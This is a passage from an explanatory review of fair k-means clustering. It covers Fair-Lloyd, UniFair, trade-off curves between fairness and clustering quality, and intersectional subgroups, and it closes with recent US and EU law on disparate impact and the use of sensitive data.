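Here n_g is the size of the group and c(x) is the centre nearest to x. Fair-Lloyd, the version of k-means designed for this aim, repeats two steps.

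1. Assign everyone to the nearest centre, as ordinary k-means does.
2. Move the centres to the positions that minimise the higher of the two groups' average costs.

With two groups, the second step is easy. In each cluster, the best centre lies on the line between the women's average and the men's average. A single weight sets every centre's position on its line, and raising it moves them all towards the same sex's averages. The algorithm searches for the weight that makes the two groups' costs equal. If no weight makes them equal, it puts the centres on the averages of the worse-off group.

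The earlier example of a small minority shows how this can help and how it can go wrong. The analyst wants two clusters from 50 people at 0, another 50 at 4, and a minority of 10 at 10.

| Centres | Majority's average cost | Minority's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 (k-means) | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0 and about 7.5 (Fair-Lloyd, started from k-means) | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 and 10 (best possible) | 4 | 0 |

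When Fair-Lloyd starts from the k-means centres, it equalises the two groups' costs and stops, even though both groups would be better off if the minority had its own centre. Equal costs are therefore not always a sign of a good solution. Running the algorithm from many random starts, as its designers did, makes this failure less likely.

The best solution also separates the minority completely, so its balance is 0. Dickerson and colleagues report earlier proofs that balance is incompatible with several distance-based aims, including cost fairness, meaning that some datasets have no clustering that satisfies both. They also give an example of the reverse problem, in which an ordinary clustering gives both groups equal shares of every cluster, but the cost-fair one leaves one group out of the clusters that may bring the best outcomes.

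*Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* reports tests on census records, credit records and photographs of celebrities. With ordinary k-means, the average cost for women was up to 15% higher than for men in the census data and up to 11% higher in the photographs. In the credit data, people with less education had costs up to 12% higher. The gap between racial groups was much wider, with the average cost for Asian and Pacific Islander people in the census data up to four times that for white people. Fair-Lloyd made the average costs identical for the two sexes in the census data and for the two education groups in the credit data, and brought the costs for men and women within 1% of each other in the photographs. The overall k-means cost rose by at most 4.1%, and running time rose by 4–8% on average. Fair-Lloyd did less well in Karra and colleagues' comparison, which used smaller samples and divided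 the credit customers by marital status.

An ordinary k-means algorithm also gives a guarantee if each person is weighted by one over the size of their group. It then minimises the sum of the two groups' average costs, which is at least the higher average and at most twice it. An algorithm within a factor c of the best k-means cost is therefore within 2c of the best cost-fair solution. For m groups, the same argument gives a factor of mc. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) improves the growth with the number of groups from m to log m / log log m.

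Cost fairness needs centres, so it doesn't apply to every kind of clustering, as *A review of clustering models in educational data science towards fairness-aware learning* (2023) points out. It also measures how well people fit their centre. A poor fit is a real burden when the centre is a hospital, but may matter very little when it is a customer profile.

### Keeping groups away from the boundary

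Two groups can have equal costs while one of them lies closer to the boundaries between clusters. A small error in the data, such as a few missing months of employment, is then more likely to move its members into another cluster. *UniFair*, from June 2026, adds this concern to cost fairness. It averages the squared distance to the nearest boundary over each group, calls the lowest group average the separation, and minimises

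average k-means cost + λ₁ × highest group cost − λ₂ × separation

In each round, the algorithm assigns everyone to the nearest centre and finds the group with the highest cost and the group closest to the boundaries. It then moves the centres slightly to lower the objective. The analyst sets both weights.

This aim can conflict with balance even more sharply than cost fairness does. The four jobseekers are an example.

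| Split by | Average cost | Highest group cost | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Support hours | 25 | 25 | 4 |

Splitting by employment is better on all three terms, so UniFair prefers to separate the sexes at any positive weights.

The objective can also fall without limit while everyone is in one cluster. This happens if one centre sits among all the people and the others move farther and farther away. Everyone is then very far from any boundary, and the empty clusters add nothing to the k-means cost. The UniFair paper argues that the cost term discourages centres from spreading too far, but this holds only for centres that have members. The algorithm evidently avoided this problem in the tests, since it moves in small steps from its starting centres and costs stayed fairly stable.

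The tests used the same four public datasets as earlier work by Karra and colleagues, with seven clusters for Adult and five for the others. Raising the weight on separation moved the worst-placed group further from the boundaries, but it slightly raised the k-means cost and sometimes the highest group cost. Raising the weight on group cost had the opposite effect on the two fairness measures, and equal weights gave a compromise.

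The only comparison with exact figures uses images of handwritten digits from two collections, with the collection as the protected attribute. The competing method, DFC, uses deep learning to make clusters independent of the protected attribute.

| Measure | UniFair | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true digits (normalised mutual information) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Average cost, by group | 0.07 and 0.06 | 0.59 and 0.26 |
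| Separation from the boundary, by group | 1.12 and 1.16 | 243.08 and 248.08 |

The two methods learn different representations, so only the ratios between the two digit collections can be compared across methods. Under DFC, one collection's clustering cost is more than twice the other's, while under UniFair the costs are close. But the collections differ in separation by only 2% under DFC, compared with about 4% under UniFair, so UniFair's advantage comes entirely from cost fairness. DFC wasn't designed to equalize either cost or separation. Digits also aren't helped or harmed by the cluster they are assigned to, so this is weak evidence about people.

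### Choosing from the whole trade-off curve

With all these methods, the analyst must set a limit or a weight before seeing how much fairness or quality will be lost. Hakim, Stoica and colleagues (2024) instead compute the whole trade-off curve, or Pareto front, in *The Fairness-Quality Trade-off in Clustering*. It contains every clustering for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

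For the six jobseekers and two clusters, the curve has only two points, a k-means cost of 96 with a balance of 0.5 and a cost of 117 with a balance of 1. Someone who required a balance of at least 0.6 would therefore get perfect balance and the higher cost. A decision-maker who saw the curve could choose between perfect balance and a balance of 0.5 with an 18% lower cost.

The algorithm starts from the centres of an ordinary clustering and adds people one at a time. It keeps a table that stores, for each possible set of group counts in the clusters, the assignment found with the lowest clustering objective. At the end it sorts these assignments by objective and discards any that is no fairer than one with a lower objective. For every point on the true curve, the result includes an assignment that is at least as fair and whose objective is at most (2 + α) times as large, where α is the approximation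 factor of the ordinary clustering algorithm.

The table can become enormous. For n people, k clusters and l groups, the running time grows as k × n^(l(k−1)). With 1,000 people and two groups, that is about 2 million steps for two clusters and 10⁵⁵ for ten. Some of this running time is unavoidable. For measures that add up unfairness over the clusters, the curve can have exponentially many points. Balance can take only about n² values, so its curve is short, but even for measures with short curves, finding the assignment that minimizes the clustering objective at a given level of fairness can be NP-hard.

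Hakim and colleagues found one measure that is easier to handle when the centres are fixed. It adds up the difference between the numbers of women and men in each cluster. To find the assignment with the lowest clustering objective for a total difference of j, the algorithm adds j dummy people and pairs everyone off. A woman and a man paired together go to whichever centre adds least to the objective for the two of them combined, and anyone paired with a dummy goes to their own nearest centre. Standard software finds the best pairing quickly. For the four jobseekers with the k-means centres, total differences of 4, 2 and 0 give objective values of 16, 116 and 216. But if the target is one woman for every three men instead of equal numbers, even finding the fairest point is NP-complete.

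In tests with two clusters on samples of 1,000 people or bicycle journeys, accepting slightly less than the maximum balance greatly reduced the clustering cost. Hakim and colleagues also tried a faster approach, running the method from *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* at many different cost limits, but it found few points on the curve and sometimes only the ordinary clustering. *A Stochastic Alternating Balance k-Means Algorithm for Fair Clustering* (2021) approximates the curve with a heuristic. It gave well-spread points on the Adult and Bank data, but they aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

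The curve helps a decision-maker choose a limit, but it doesn't resolve the critique by Dickerson and colleagues. Its axes are clustering cost and group counts, so the decision-maker still has to judge how much each matters to the people affected.

### Subgroups that the totals hide

Separate limits on two attributes can miss their combinations, as the earlier example of race and sex showed, and people in one combination can end up much worse off. Suppose 400 people are split equally by sex and by age, and each person in one of two clusters gets a training place.

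| | Training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Older women | 20 | 80 |
| Older men | 60 | 40 |
| Younger women | 60 | 40 |
| Younger men | 60 | 40 |

Women make up 40% of one cluster and 60% of the other, and so do older people. These shares are within the 40% to 62.5% range that a tolerance of 0.2 allows. Yet only a fifth of older women get a place, compared with three-fifths of everyone else. *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering* warns about this kind of gerrymandering, in which a clustering satisfies a group rule by targeting part of a protected group.

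Cost fairness has the same weakness. If the four subgroups are the same size, and the average cost is 9 for older women and younger men but 1 for younger women and older men, the average is 5 for each sex and each age group.

Setting limits for each combination would catch the problem, since older women make up only 10% of the training cluster and the lower limit would be 20%. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves, for its own measure, that protecting every full combination also protects each attribute alone. The same is true of proportional limits on group shares. If older women and younger women are both within their limits, women as a whole are too, but keeping women as a whole within limits doesn't guarantee that both subgroups are.

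But the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) notes that the law often prohibits discrimination on 10 to 20 attributes. Ten yes/no attributes give 20 groups if each attribute is considered separately, but 1,024 if all ten are combined, by the counts in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020). A dataset of 5,000 people would then average about five people per combination. *A Deep Latent Factor Graph Clustering with Fairness-Utility Trade-off Perspective* (2025) describes a way to enforce parity over all combinations, but parity means little in groups that small.

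Some measures weight each subgroup's disadvantage by its size. This makes estimates more stable, but a small subgroup can fare badly with little effect on the result. Comparing the best-off and worst-off subgroups avoids this problem, but *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that it requires data on every subgroup. An analyst with limited data probably has to choose a few subgroups that matter for the service, such as older women in a job programme, and check those directly.

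### What the law allows

Balance was inspired by disparate impact, the American legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, but balance is not the legal test. The 80% rule usually compares selection rates. In the training example, 40% of women and 60% of men get a place. The ratio is two-thirds, which fails the rule even though the clusters are within limits that researchers derived from it.

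The US government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine since an executive order of April 2025. In September 2025, the federal employment agency told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Education Department did the same in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on July 24. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports a matching rule from the health department on the same day. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, as the National Law Review explains, so they cannot take over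 enforcement.

Employment law is different because Title VII, under which *Griggs* arose, itself prohibits disparate impact and lets individuals sue. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the Title VI changes leave this in place. Some state laws also still prohibit practices with a disparate impact. But HR Dive reports that the Justice Department has since issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional, partly because they may push organisations into race-based decisions. Critics dispute this reasoning, but it offers an obvious way to challenge a clustering method that moves people between clusters by race to fill a quota.

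European law has separate rules for the data these methods need. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, and they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. Even where the law permits processing someone's ethnic origin, equality law still governs whether they can be assigned to a cluster because of it.
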